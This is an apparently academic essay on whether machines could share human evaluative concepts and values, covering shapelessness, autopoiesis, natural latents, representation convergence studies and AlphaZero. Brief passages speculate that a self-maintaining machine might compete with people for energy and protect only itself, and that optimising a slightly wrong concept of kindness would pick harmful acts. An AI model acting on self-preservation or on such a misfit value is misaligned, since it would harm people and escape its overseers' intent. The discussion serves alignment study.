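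McDowell accepted that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some neutral respect, a relation philosophers call supervenience. But he denied that cruel acts must therefore form a group that someone could pick out in neutral terms. An outsider who didn't understand cruelty might be unable to see why the acts belonged together, or to continue the list, however many examples we gave. According to the shapelessness thesis, evaluative concepts have no unifying pattern, or shape, in neutral terms.

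The usual support for the thesis is examples. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes one from Simon Kirchin about a young child who desperately wants chocolate. Refusing to share it with her might be cruel, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. Sharing it might be kinder still if somebody has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin thinks such variations could go on indefinitely. However, Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the thesis, and the strongest conclusion he has seen defended is that, for all we know, it is true.

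If the thesis is true, a machine outside our evaluative outlook could not share our value concepts. It could not share our values either, because it could not consistently favour kind acts without being able to tell which acts are kind. We could still understand a machine with a goal like computing digits of pi. But if a machine developed thick concepts of its own, we would be outside its outlook and might never learn to predict what it would favour.

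### Learning from finite examples

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) argues, by contrast, that evaluative words must follow some pattern, because people learn them from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases.

The pattern can be complex. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games have overlapping similarities but no single feature in common. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reports the reply that such things still share an either-or pattern. Suppose that chess and tennis have competition in common, tennis and catch have a ball, and catch and leapfrog have physical play without a score. None of these features is common to all four games, but each game has at least one of them, and a learner could pick up that pattern.

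Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that if cruel acts shared no pattern that could be described in neutral terms, it would be incredible that people applied the word "cruel" so consistently. Moral verdicts seem to follow the facts. Someone who hears that a man broke a promise may think he acted wrongly, change her mind on learning that he did it to save a life, and change it back on learning that many more people died as a result. Kirchin's chocolate example has the same structure. He takes the reversals as a sign that no neutral description might fully capture kindness, but each reversal also follows from a new fact. A very long pattern would explain both why the verdicts keep reversing and why each reversal follows from a new fact.

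Tsu defends shapelessness against this reply with several objections. One, from the philosopher Jay Garfield, is that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, yet hardly anyone has tried to state the pattern for "game". Another relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. This suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. Tsu also points out that people use the word "jade" consistently even though it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry.

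### What a statistical learner adds

Neural networks weaken these objections. A network adjusts many internal weights until its outputs fit the examples, and then classifies new ones. It can learn to recognise birds even though nobody can write out the rule it uses, so a learnable pattern need not be short or clear. The network also doesn't need a feature that all birds share. It can treat robins as typical and penguins as unusual, and can learn a word that covers two minerals.

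Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the victim consented, completely describe every possible act, so that there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of act. Supervenience guarantees that each kind has a single verdict, so a complete table of verdicts exists in principle. But if the verdicts followed no pattern, as if set by coin tosses, a learner that had studied 10,000 of them would judge only half of the rest correctly. A learner that judged 95% of the rest correctly would have found a pattern in the facts.

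Language models learn from human writing, which is full of evaluative words like "heartless" and "poor thing", so they do not provide this test. McDowell's outsider knows only the neutral facts and which acts people call cruel, but a language model has also read people's arguments, novels and apologies. If Heylighen is right that recent models resolve moral dilemmas quite well, this may show only that an outsider can learn much of our outlook by reading.

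Roberts points out that a weaker version of the argument about outsiders concludes only that an outsider is very unlikely to be able to imitate insiders, because the relevant facts are too hard to detect directly. This difficulty is less of a problem for a machine, which can study far more examples than any person.

Väyrynen's main objection is that all of this applies to other concepts too. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in independent terms, and specifying what counts as painful seems to require an understanding of pain. Yet programs learn to recognise horses in photographs. McDowell could accept the comparison, since he thinks that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire through training. But a pocket calculator continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 as we do. Either it is part of the practice without having had a human upbringing,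 or it only imitates the practice, but so well that the difference never appears.

The difference might well appear with evaluative words. Tsu describes an elderly man who dances in colourful costumes for his aged parents, which a Chinese observer would recognise as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances and notice what they had in common without understanding why they were pious. He would then probably miss a pious act that involved no dancing.

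### Cruelty in ordinary and unusual cases

The table compares two attempts to define cruelty in neutral terms with the verdicts most people would probably give. Väyrynen quotes the first four cases from the philosopher Margaret Little, and the last two are invented.

| Act | Causes pain | Knowingly causes pain that does the sufferer no good | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog | Yes | Yes | Cruel |
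| Teasing a sensitive person | Yes | Yes | Cruel |
| Performing a spinal tap, in which a doctor draws fluid through a needle | Yes | No | Not cruel |
| Forgetting to invite someone to a party | Yes | No | Sometimes cruel |
| Accepting a job that a rival badly wanted | Yes | Yes | Not cruel |
| Giving a dying man false hope, as a joke he never discovers | No | No | Cruel |

Defining cruelty as causing pain gives the wrong answer for the spinal tap, the job and the joke. The longer definition corrects only the spinal tap, and it cannot explain why forgetting an invitation is sometimes cruel. One could add conditions about fair competition, mockery and what a friend ought to remember. A statistical learner makes many such corrections without stating them, so it would probably handle ordinary cases fairly quickly.

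More than one pattern may fit the ordinary cases. Suppose that nearly every cruel act in the training examples made the victim cry out or protest. A learner that relied on visible distress would do as well as one that relied on harm to the victim, until it met the dying man or a fish. People disagree about whether it is cruel to leave a fish gasping on a deck, mostly because they disagree about whether fish suffer. Hardly anyone thinks it matters that fish are silent. One could test a learner by telling it that fish do feel pain. If it has the concept of cruelty, it should change its verdict, while a detector of cries and protests would have no reason to.

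People's attitudes can also affect which cases they apply a word to. Roberts discusses Simon Blackburn's example of people who say "fat" with a sneer but may not apply the word in that sense to the singer Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him. A learner that tracked only weight would wrongly apply it to him. To avoid this mistake, the learner would need to know what these people admire, but it would not have to admire or despise anyone itself. Learning the exceptions is difficult because there may be no end to the reasons for making one.

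Passing any number of tests would not prove that a machine learner would get the next case right. The same is true of a child, but we trust a child who has used "cruel" correctly ten times partly because she is built like us and can imagine how a new case would feel. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a machine lacks this shortcut.

People born unable to feel pain offer limited evidence of how much feeling it matters to understanding it. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found that such people rated the pain in facial expressions and in verbal descriptions of painful situations much as others did. They gave lower ratings than others to video clips of painful events when they could not see or hear the victim react. People can evidently grasp much of the concept of pain without feeling it, though feeling it helps when the sufferer's reaction is missing. These people still had other unpleasant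 feelings to draw on, so the study cannot show what a system with no feelings at all would miss. Lack of feeling is therefore a reason to expect that a system would fail to share human concepts in some unusual cases, but not a reason to think it could not share them at all.

### Values from self-maintenance

Even a perfect grasp of "cruel" would not give a machine what Heylighen calls inherent values. He traces these to autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually produce their own parts. It needs a steady supply of resources and a way to expel waste, and the organism dies if the process stops. Some conditions are good or bad for an animal in a way that nothing is for a river. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to a water hole, but a river that runs dry does nothing to find more water.

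Natural selection eliminates organisms that consistently get this distinction wrong. An organism does better if it can reject a bad action before the action kills it. Heylighen uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for any mechanism that does this. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Even a single cell has a membrane that admits some molecules and excludes others, and a bacterium changes direction when nearby food grows scarcer.

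Evolution then added selectors that look further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush. Humans add beliefs, reasoning and social norms to these older mechanisms. No single score combines them all. Fear may have little influence on an animal approaching food until a twig cracks, and then fear controls what it does. People can also reflect on what their selectors favour and choose their own goals.

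According to Heylighen, AI systems lack inherent values, which would come from a drive to maintain themselves and would persist outside their exchanges with people. A language model stops if the power fails, but data-centre staff and hardware keep the electricity flowing, and the supply does not affect the model's decisions. Developers and users select AI systems for their usefulness, not for their ability to survive. The systems therefore have acquired preferences, which they learn from people and apply to people's requests.

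Heylighen also concludes that language models lack valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience, because he thinks it requires a life that the experience can help or harm. A serious upset changes a person's hormones, muscle tension, digestion and later behaviour. A language model may write that a remark made it anxious, but its weights don't change, and deleting the conversation removes any trace of the anxiety.

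Part of this describes how companies currently run their models, and they could run them differently, for instance by letting the weights change after each conversation. A more serious difficulty is that Heylighen regards reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection too. A trained model therefore has selectors, but they stand in for users' approval instead of survival. He treats only survival, growth and reproduction as a system's own concerns. Yet Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die. The urge to swim upstream helps spread the salmon's genes but does the fish itself little good. If that urge is an inherent value, a value can be inherent without serving the individual that has it, and it is less clear why a selector for usefulness could not be an inherent value too.

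Heylighen accepts that language models imitate human value judgements remarkably well, so his argument does not count against machines sharing human value concepts. It counts against their sharing human values only if a system must have a stake in its own survival to favour anything for its own sake. Yet people sometimes die for strangers or for a cause. Self-maintenance may explain how their ancestors came to have values, but it is not what those people are trying to achieve.

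### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that have a stake in their own survival. They suggested using soft materials and many sensors to build robots that regulate themselves in a way similar to homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature within the limits it needs to survive. They thought such robots might acquire an equivalent of feeling.

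An invented robot, much simpler than anything they had in mind, shows how regulation can give actions a value. The robot's discomfort is

d = |charge − 80| + |temperature − 30|

where charge is a percentage, temperature is in degrees Celsius, and the bars mean the size of the difference. Its reward for an action is the amount by which d falls. Charging fills the battery to 80% but heats the robot by 5 degrees. Resting uses 2 percentage points of charge and cools the robot to 30 degrees.

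| Robot's present state | Discomfort now | Reward for charging | Reward for resting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% charge, 35 °C | 25 | 15 | 3 |
| 78% charge, 35 °C | 7 | −3 | 3 |

The robot charges when its battery is low and rests when the battery is nearly full, much as food appeals more to a hungry person than to one who has just eaten. It needs no human examples to do this, and we could easily understand its values. But a designer chose the numbers 80 and 30. A thermostat also has a target temperature, and nobody thinks it feels discomfort in the cold. An organism's targets are less arbitrary because it dies if it strays too far from them.

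Heylighen thinks a robot body is unlikely to be enough. A typical robot is made of hard, inert material and needs only electricity, while an organism's cells, hormones and tissues are sensitive to small changes in the conditions it needs to survive. Soft materials would meet part of this objection, but they would not by themselves enable a robot to rebuild its own parts. Heylighen thinks we are not yet ready to build an artificial system with the necessary autonomy and sensitivity, but he does not claim that only biological organisms can have feelings.

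Building a machine that has to keep itself going might also be unwise. Heylighen says present AI has no desire to dominate anyone, because it did not evolve by competing for resources. A machine that had to maintain itself might value energy and its own safety in a way we would recognise. It might then compete with us for electricity, and homeostasis gives it no reason to protect anyone but itself.

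### The mammalian part of human values

Bacteria maintain themselves too, so self-maintenance cannot by itself account for kindness. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into three parts: the values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they rely on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The circuits for these emotions are concentrated below the cortex, in brain regions that differ less between species than the cortex does.

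A robot with homeostasis, which keeps internal variables such as battery charge within set limits, might plausibly develop something like seeking and fear. Care and grief are harder to produce this way, because they concern other individuals. A young mammal panics when it loses its caregiver, and this distress drives it towards company. If kindness has a biological root, it is more likely to be in this attachment to others than in the regulation of temperature.

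Sarma and Hay suggest starting an AI with roughly mammalian values and letting it refine them by observing people and inferring what they want. A better starting point would let it learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes. They also suspect that human values conflict less than they seem to. In their example, one friend wants Indian food because she likes spice, another wants Italian because he likes noodles, and Thai food would satisfy both. Choosing a restaurant is weak evidence for such a hopeful view of cultural conflict. They propose testing their wider theory by comparing the goals a program infers from videos of people, other mammals and non-mammals.

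The seven mammalian emotional systems would not be enough to make a machine good. They include rage, and a bear that cares for her cubs may attack a hiker to protect them. Fairness and honesty are not among the seven, so a machine would have to acquire them through cognition and culture. If designers copied the systems from mammals, the machine's values would no longer come only from mathematics, logic and statistics.

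If Sarma and Hay are right, a machine could also have one part of human values without the others. A dog shares some of our values, since it cares for its young and grieves, but it has few of our concepts and no concept of cruelty. A language model may share many of our concepts, and sort acts into cruel and kind much as we do, but still have few or none of our values and nothing like the dog's attachments.

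### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state is pain because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Damage causes pain, which in turn causes withdrawal, distress and a lasting tendency to avoid the source of the damage. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that an octopus could be in pain although its nervous system is very different from ours. Väyrynen notes that, on this view, the physical systems that support a mental state may have nothing in common except the ability to support that role. Silicon would then do as well as living tissue if it supported the same role.

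This is a good answer to anyone who thinks feelings require flesh, but Heylighen does not think so. He requires a process that produces and maintains itself, which is also a matter of what a system does. The disagreement is about how much of a feeling's role a system must fill. If ranking options and guiding choices is enough, an ordinary chess program qualifies. If the state must also signal a threat to the system, outlast the event that caused it and affect unrelated behaviour, the robot with the battery has a little of what is needed, and a language model with fixed weights and no record of past conversations has even less.

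Some philosophers object that a system could function in every way as if it had feelings and still feel nothing, and no agreed test could settle whether they are right. None of the three grades of recognisability depends on the answer, because value-sharing requires only that a system favour something for its own sake. A machine would share one of our values if it relieved a stranger's pain by giving up energy it needed, and did so for no further reason. People who think kindness must include felt concern would still hesitate to call the machine kind.

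## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

A machine that learns "cruel" from examples depends on people to choose the examples. Some researchers think the structure of the world leads very different learners to many of the same concepts, called natural abstractions, without a teacher. Temperature is a likely example, and "dog" is a plausible one. If cruelty and fairness were natural abstractions too, a machine whose values were built only from mathematics, logic and statistics might still classify acts much as we do.

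### Why compression favours shared concepts

Every learner has limited memory and computing time, so it gains from describing the same observations more briefly, and one way to do that is to group similar things. Say a learner records 20 yes-or-no features for each of 1,000 animals, which takes 20,000 bits. The animals are of two kinds, and each animal differs from the standard for its kind in exactly one feature. The learner can store the two standards once, for 40 bits, and then record each animal's kind (1 bit) and its unusual feature (log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits). The total is about 5,360 bits. A second learner built quite differently would save as much by dividing the animals in the same way, and would usually save less by dividing them differently.

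In May 2026 the essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applied this reasoning to much of what we know. A full description of an apple's atoms would need about 10²⁵ variables, but a handful, such as position and momentum, are often enough to predict where the apple will go. Arithmetic also saves bits, because someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need separate facts for sheep and coins. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would discover arithmetic, geometry and the concept of objects that persist. Aliens of roughly our size who lived much as we do would probably also have concepts like "container" and "tool". It predicts that mainly aliens who had studied the Earth would have "chair", "money" and "promise".

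The grouping may depend on how the learner describes things. One commenter on the essay points out that colours can be close on one scale and far apart on another. A nearly black red and a nearly black green have almost the same amounts of red, green and blue light, but their hues are a third of the colour wheel apart. Another commenter replies that information theory avoids this problem. It measures how much we can learn about one thing from another, and that amount stays the same if we rename the possible values of either thing without merging any of them.

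### Natural latents

The most precise version of this idea uses latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ (the Greek capital lambda). They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, learning about one part gives no further information about the other.
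- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero or close to it, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. We can estimate it from any small region of the container, and once we know it, the motion of the molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about the motion in a distant one.

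A biased coin illustrates both conditions. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this watches two sets of 500 flips. The first set contains about 350 heads, so she estimates the bias at 70%, give or take about 2 percentage points. The second set alone would give nearly the same estimate, so the bias is redundant.

Her expectations for the second half illustrate mediation. If she began with no idea of the bias, she expected 250 heads in the second half, but after seeing 350 in the first she expects about 350. If somebody had told her at the start that the bias was 70%, she would have expected 350 heads in the second half whatever happened in the first.

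Other summaries of the same flips fail one condition or the other.

| What the observer keeps | Makes the halves independent? | Recoverable from either half? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, to within a few percentage points |
| Whether the coin favours heads | No | Nearly always |
| The full record of the first half | Yes | No |

Knowing only that the coin favours heads is not enough, because it might land heads 55% or 95% of the time, and the first half of the flips would help show which. The full record contains too much detail, since nobody could reconstruct the 500 flips in one half from those in the other.

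Wentworth and Lorell work out a similar case with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, assuming every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1, about which side came up more often in the other. Almost all of this comes from coins that are close to fair. With two halves of 500, the same method gives roughly 0.08 bits.

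### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers. This is because Alice's latent can be recovered from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is information that the two variables share. Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must contain that information too.

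They also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might use the full record of either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either makes the two parts independent. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must be recoverable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other. These results hold approximately when the conditions do, which matters because exact natural latents are rare.

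The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide up the part of the world in question in the same way and make the same predictions about it, though they may disagree about everything else. A machine that predicted both parts better than we do would fall outside the theorem, and people worry most about machines like that. The theorem also assumes that Bob's latents explain the whole connection between the parts. For many pairs of things, no natural latent exists, even approximately.

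A learner can also store the information needed to work out a concept without having the concept. If Bob memorises the first 500 flips, the coin's bias can be calculated from what he has stored, but he may never have thought about bias. The theorem doesn't limit how long the calculation might take. For a large neural network, the translation could exist and still be too complicated for anyone to find.

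Wentworth and Lorell also give a less formal, intuitive reason to expect that learners will often use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the parts, so it suits a learner with little memory. It is also the largest summary that can be worked out from either part alone, so it suits a learner that may lose some of its observations. Experiments are needed to test whether real learners behave this way.

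### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Most of the experiments compare neural networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and usually gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, with pictures and sentences as the shadows.

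Huh and colleagues compared a network trained only on images with one trained only on text, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 other pictures that the image network placed nearest to it and the 10 other captions that the text network placed nearest to its caption. The picture's score is the share of those 10 pictures whose own captions are among those 10 captions. If a picture of a lighthouse has 2 such matches, its score is 0.2. The overall score is the average over all the pictures.

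Better language models matched image networks more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two shared between one and two of 10 nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01 for a collection of 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. In a separate comparison of 78 image networks, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks also tended to resemble one another.

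"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models might come to represent the world in similar ways. The more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. In one of the paper's examples, language models that have only read about colours arrange them much as people do when judging which ones look alike. Counting which colours occur near each other in photographs gives roughly the same arrangement.

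Huh and colleagues also say their argument holds only for systems that do many different things well, because a system built for one purpose may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. An agent with a purely mathematical goal, such as computing digits of pi on a secure computer, might need to know very little about the world. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build machines that imitate people, which could itself make the machines' representations more human. They also acknowledge that no picture conveys a thought like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Many evaluative concepts are at least that abstract, so agreement about photographs may be a poor guide to whether learners would share them.

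### Tests of the hypothesis

*Representing Beauty* (2025) applies the hypothesis to aesthetics. As support, it cites research that translated between different networks' representations without any examples of which items corresponded. This is a demanding test because the translation works only if both networks arrange their representations in a similar overall shape.

Later studies have been less favourable to the idea that different learners arrive at the same concepts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the number of values in each representation. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks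 with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each allow 1,600, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of the inputs, so that one network's list for a dog might go with the other's list for a teapot. They then checked whether the real score was higher than the shuffled scores. The trend towards convergence largely disappeared on measures of overall shape. Image and text networks still agreed substantially on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast between these results is hard to interpret, because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

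A larger collection of pictures weakens even the agreement about neighbours. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suspected that networks tested on 1,024 pictures often agreed because they had so few alternatives. If a collection contains only two cars, each network will probably put them together. If it contains many, an image network may match a car with another in the same pose, while a text network matches its caption with one about the same model of car.

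When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for 10 neighbours between image and text networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is fewer than one shared neighbour in 100, though still far above chance. Pairs of image networks and pairs of text networks scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on similarly large collections, so size alone does not explain the drop. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between image and text stayed about the same at every size. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Gröger and colleagues had also used neighbourhoods of about 1%, so the agreement they found may be equally coarse.

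Koepke and colleagues also found that language models stronger than those in the original study did not continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly continued it on two measures of language prediction. Longer captions brought text and image networks closer together, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words.

Coarse agreement between learners may be enough for distinguishing a dog from a teapot, but it is less encouraging for thick concepts, where people care a lot about small differences. A spinal tap and a deliberate stabbing may both involve a sharp object, a back and a person in pain, yet people judge them very differently.

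Even a much closer match between networks would not show what their internal signals represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a signal appears when a network processes a picture of a dog or a picture of a fox at dusk. The signal might mean "dog", in which case the response to the fox is an error, or it might mean "dog or fox at dusk". Two networks with the same signal would match perfectly on either reading. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

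The experiments also relied on photographs that people took and captions that people wrote. They are therefore good evidence that different networks find some of the same broad patterns in human data, but hardly any evidence about a learner that has never encountered such data.

### Agreement that depends on circumstances

The 2026 essay sets out the convergent abstraction hypothesis, a more modest explanation of why different learners often reach the same concepts. On this view, they do so because they share environments and pressures, and they may stop agreeing when these change. The essay compares this with how sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors. All three needed to swim fast without wasting energy. But all three also had a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the sea without one, look nothing like them.

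A critic of the essay argues that it doesn't distinguish its view clearly enough from natural abstractions. Every learner needs to predict well and save resources, the critic says, so if these are the only pressures that matter, a concept that depends on them is natural after all. That seems right, but the dispute is then about how many other conditions a concept depends on, such as the learner's architecture, its training or the society it lives in.

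The essay's main example is image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. They usually agree with people about ordinary photographs. But someone who knows how a classifier works can make barely visible changes to a photograph of an apple that cause the classifier to confidently label it a toaster. If a program keeps adjusting an image to raise the classifier's score for "apple", the result may look nothing like an apple to us. So the classifier's concept of an apple matches ours on the pictures it is likely to be given, but differs on pictures that only a deliberate search would find.

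Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that part of the cause is how classifiers learn. A person sees an object from changing distances and angles, and their eyes constantly make small movements, while a classifier learns from single labelled images. They therefore gave their classifier several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, each with random noise and small shifts. They also combined the predictions of the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer's prediction wrong often leaves the earlier layers' predictions correct.

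They reported that this made the classifier much harder to fool, and that people could understand the changes needed to fool it. In the essay's examples, an elephant became a dinosaur when it turned green and grew spikes, and a cloud became a mountain when it gained a dark outline. The essay takes this as a sign that learners converge on our visual concepts, but only if they have to recognise things at several scales.

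The claim about robustness failed when retested. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used stronger attacks and reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on one set of images and from 48% to 14% on another, although some of the attacks' changes to the images were still easy to interpret. The architecture probably did make the classifier's concepts somewhat more human. But even when a concept looks human in ordinary use and in some of its mistakes, a determined search can still find cases where it differs from ours.

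This matters for values because an agent that pursues a goal is itself conducting a determined search. Suppose a machine's concept of kindness matches ours for all but 1 act in 10,000. If it judged acts as they came up, we might not notice an error for years. But if it considered a million possible acts and performed the one it scored as kindest, it would misjudge about 100 of them, and any act it seriously overrated could easily get the highest score.

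### Two claims about human values

The statement that human values are a natural abstraction could mean either of two things:

1. Any sufficiently capable mind would form concepts such as cruelty and fairness, even if it had never encountered people.
2. Any mind that studied people closely would form a concept of what people value, because it would need one to predict them.

Only the first would let a machine reach our evaluative concepts without human data.

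Suppose two separate juries in a village judge the same act. An outsider can infer fairly reliably from either verdict whether the village counts the act as cruel. Once the outsider knows that, learning one verdict does little to help predict the other. "What this village calls cruel" therefore roughly meets Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions for a natural latent. But the concept connects the two juries' verdicts, so a learner with no information about the villagers would have no reason to form it.

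A learner might acquire parts of the concept of cruelty without studying people. An injury to an animal affects how it moves, what it eats and the chemistry of its blood, so a learner that studied only wildlife would probably find a concept of injury useful. Cruelty also involves what the person causing the injury knows and intends, and perhaps other people's disapproval. The learner might form a concept of intention by studying predators. It is harder to see how it would form a concept of disapproval unless it studied creatures that judge one another.

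*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that some concepts are more likely to be shared than others. It predicts that capable machines will share perceptual concepts such as "dog", since there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people use. It also predicts that they will move beyond our theoretical concepts, as physicists have moved beyond those of the ancient Greeks. A third group consists of concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as "pawn". Nobody would group pieces of wood this way unless they already wanted to play chess.

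"Fair" and "cruel" may belong partly to this third group. If we have a concept of fairness because we need to share things without constant fighting, an agent with nothing to share would have little use for it. Another commenter on the 2026 essay suggests that the concept of "good" similarly comes from the evolution of intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups, mostly with non-relatives. He thinks intelligent insects that lived like ants might not share it. But an agent with the same purpose as us might well form the same concept. Chess programs that learn by self-play offer a limited test of this, since they share a purpose with human players but not their history.

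The first claim therefore has little direct support. The second has more, because different networks find similar broad categories in pictures and text made by people, and language models also appear to represent moral distinctions. Even so, "what people value" may not be a single concept. *Convergence of abstractions* observes that people tend to share concepts like "cat" and "pain" but disagree about how "freedom" applies to particular situations. If people with similar brains and a common language do not share one concept of freedom, a machine that studied them would probably learn several.

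Neither claim, even if true, would give the machine a motive. Mediation and redundancy are conditions on probabilities, and two learners can agree on probabilities but want different outcomes. For example, two gamblers can agree exactly about a coin's bias while one hopes for heads and the other for tails.

*Convergence of abstractions* expresses the hope that directing the machine towards its representation of human values would be relatively simple once that representation was accurate. The experiments with classifiers suggest that accuracy may be the harder part, since a rough concept of what people value could be good enough to predict what they will buy or how they will vote.

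## What game-playing programs learned to value without human examples

Researchers looking for concepts that different networks share have mostly compared networks that learned from photographs and captions made by people. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. People gave it the rules, including what counts as winning, and it learned by playing against itself which positions were worth having. It is therefore the clearest case so far of a machine whose standards of evaluation are formal in origin. Chess is a good place to compare those standards with ours because people have written for centuries about what makes a position good or bad.

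### How AlphaZero learns what a position is worth

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a value v, which is its estimate of how the game will end. As Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so v always lies between −1 and 1. The network's weights are random at first, so its estimates mean nothing. Training then repeats the following steps:

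1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, mostly following moves that look promising.
2. At the end of each simulation, the network estimates v for the position reached, and the search uses that estimate to update its score for the moves that led there.
3. The program plays the move that the search tried most often, with some randomness early in the game so that the games differ.
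4. After the game, training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to the actual result and the move probabilities move closer to the search's choices.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network takes over the playing.

Suppose 100 games pass through positions the network cannot distinguish, and the player to move wins 60, draws 30 and loses 10. The average result is (60 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.5, so training pushes v towards 0.5. If the player to move had an extra rook in most of these positions, the network can learn that extra rooks tend to go with winning, without that rule being programmed in. Search keeps improving the network because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, and the network then learns to guess those moves.

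### Human concepts inside the network

Each main layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into 16,384 unlabelled numbers. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether those numbers contained the concepts chess players use. They took many of their definitions of these concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores positions with human-written formulas. These included material (the strength of each side's remaining pieces), king safety, and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They also wrote 116 definitions themselves.

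For each concept, the researchers looked for a linear probe, a formula that multiplies some of the network's numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the probe reproduces the concept's score on new positions, the network contains the information in an easily accessible form. They fitted most probes on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. A probe can also succeed because a concept is easy to calculate from the board, so they tried the same probes on the board and on a network with random weights.

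Many concepts were much easier to recover from the trained network. The usual measure of success, r², is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always giving the average. An earlier version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall score of a position. Probes could also detect whether a player was threatening checkmate on the next move. They did badly on some concepts, many about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

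The researchers then tried to predict AlphaZero's own value v from six of Stockfish's concepts. Each concept's weight showed how strongly it was associated with a high v. They repeated the analysis on copies of the network saved during training, which showed when each association appeared.

| Training steps, out of 1,000,000 | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space (control of territory) begin to predict v |
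| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict v |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The program adopts many standard human openings |
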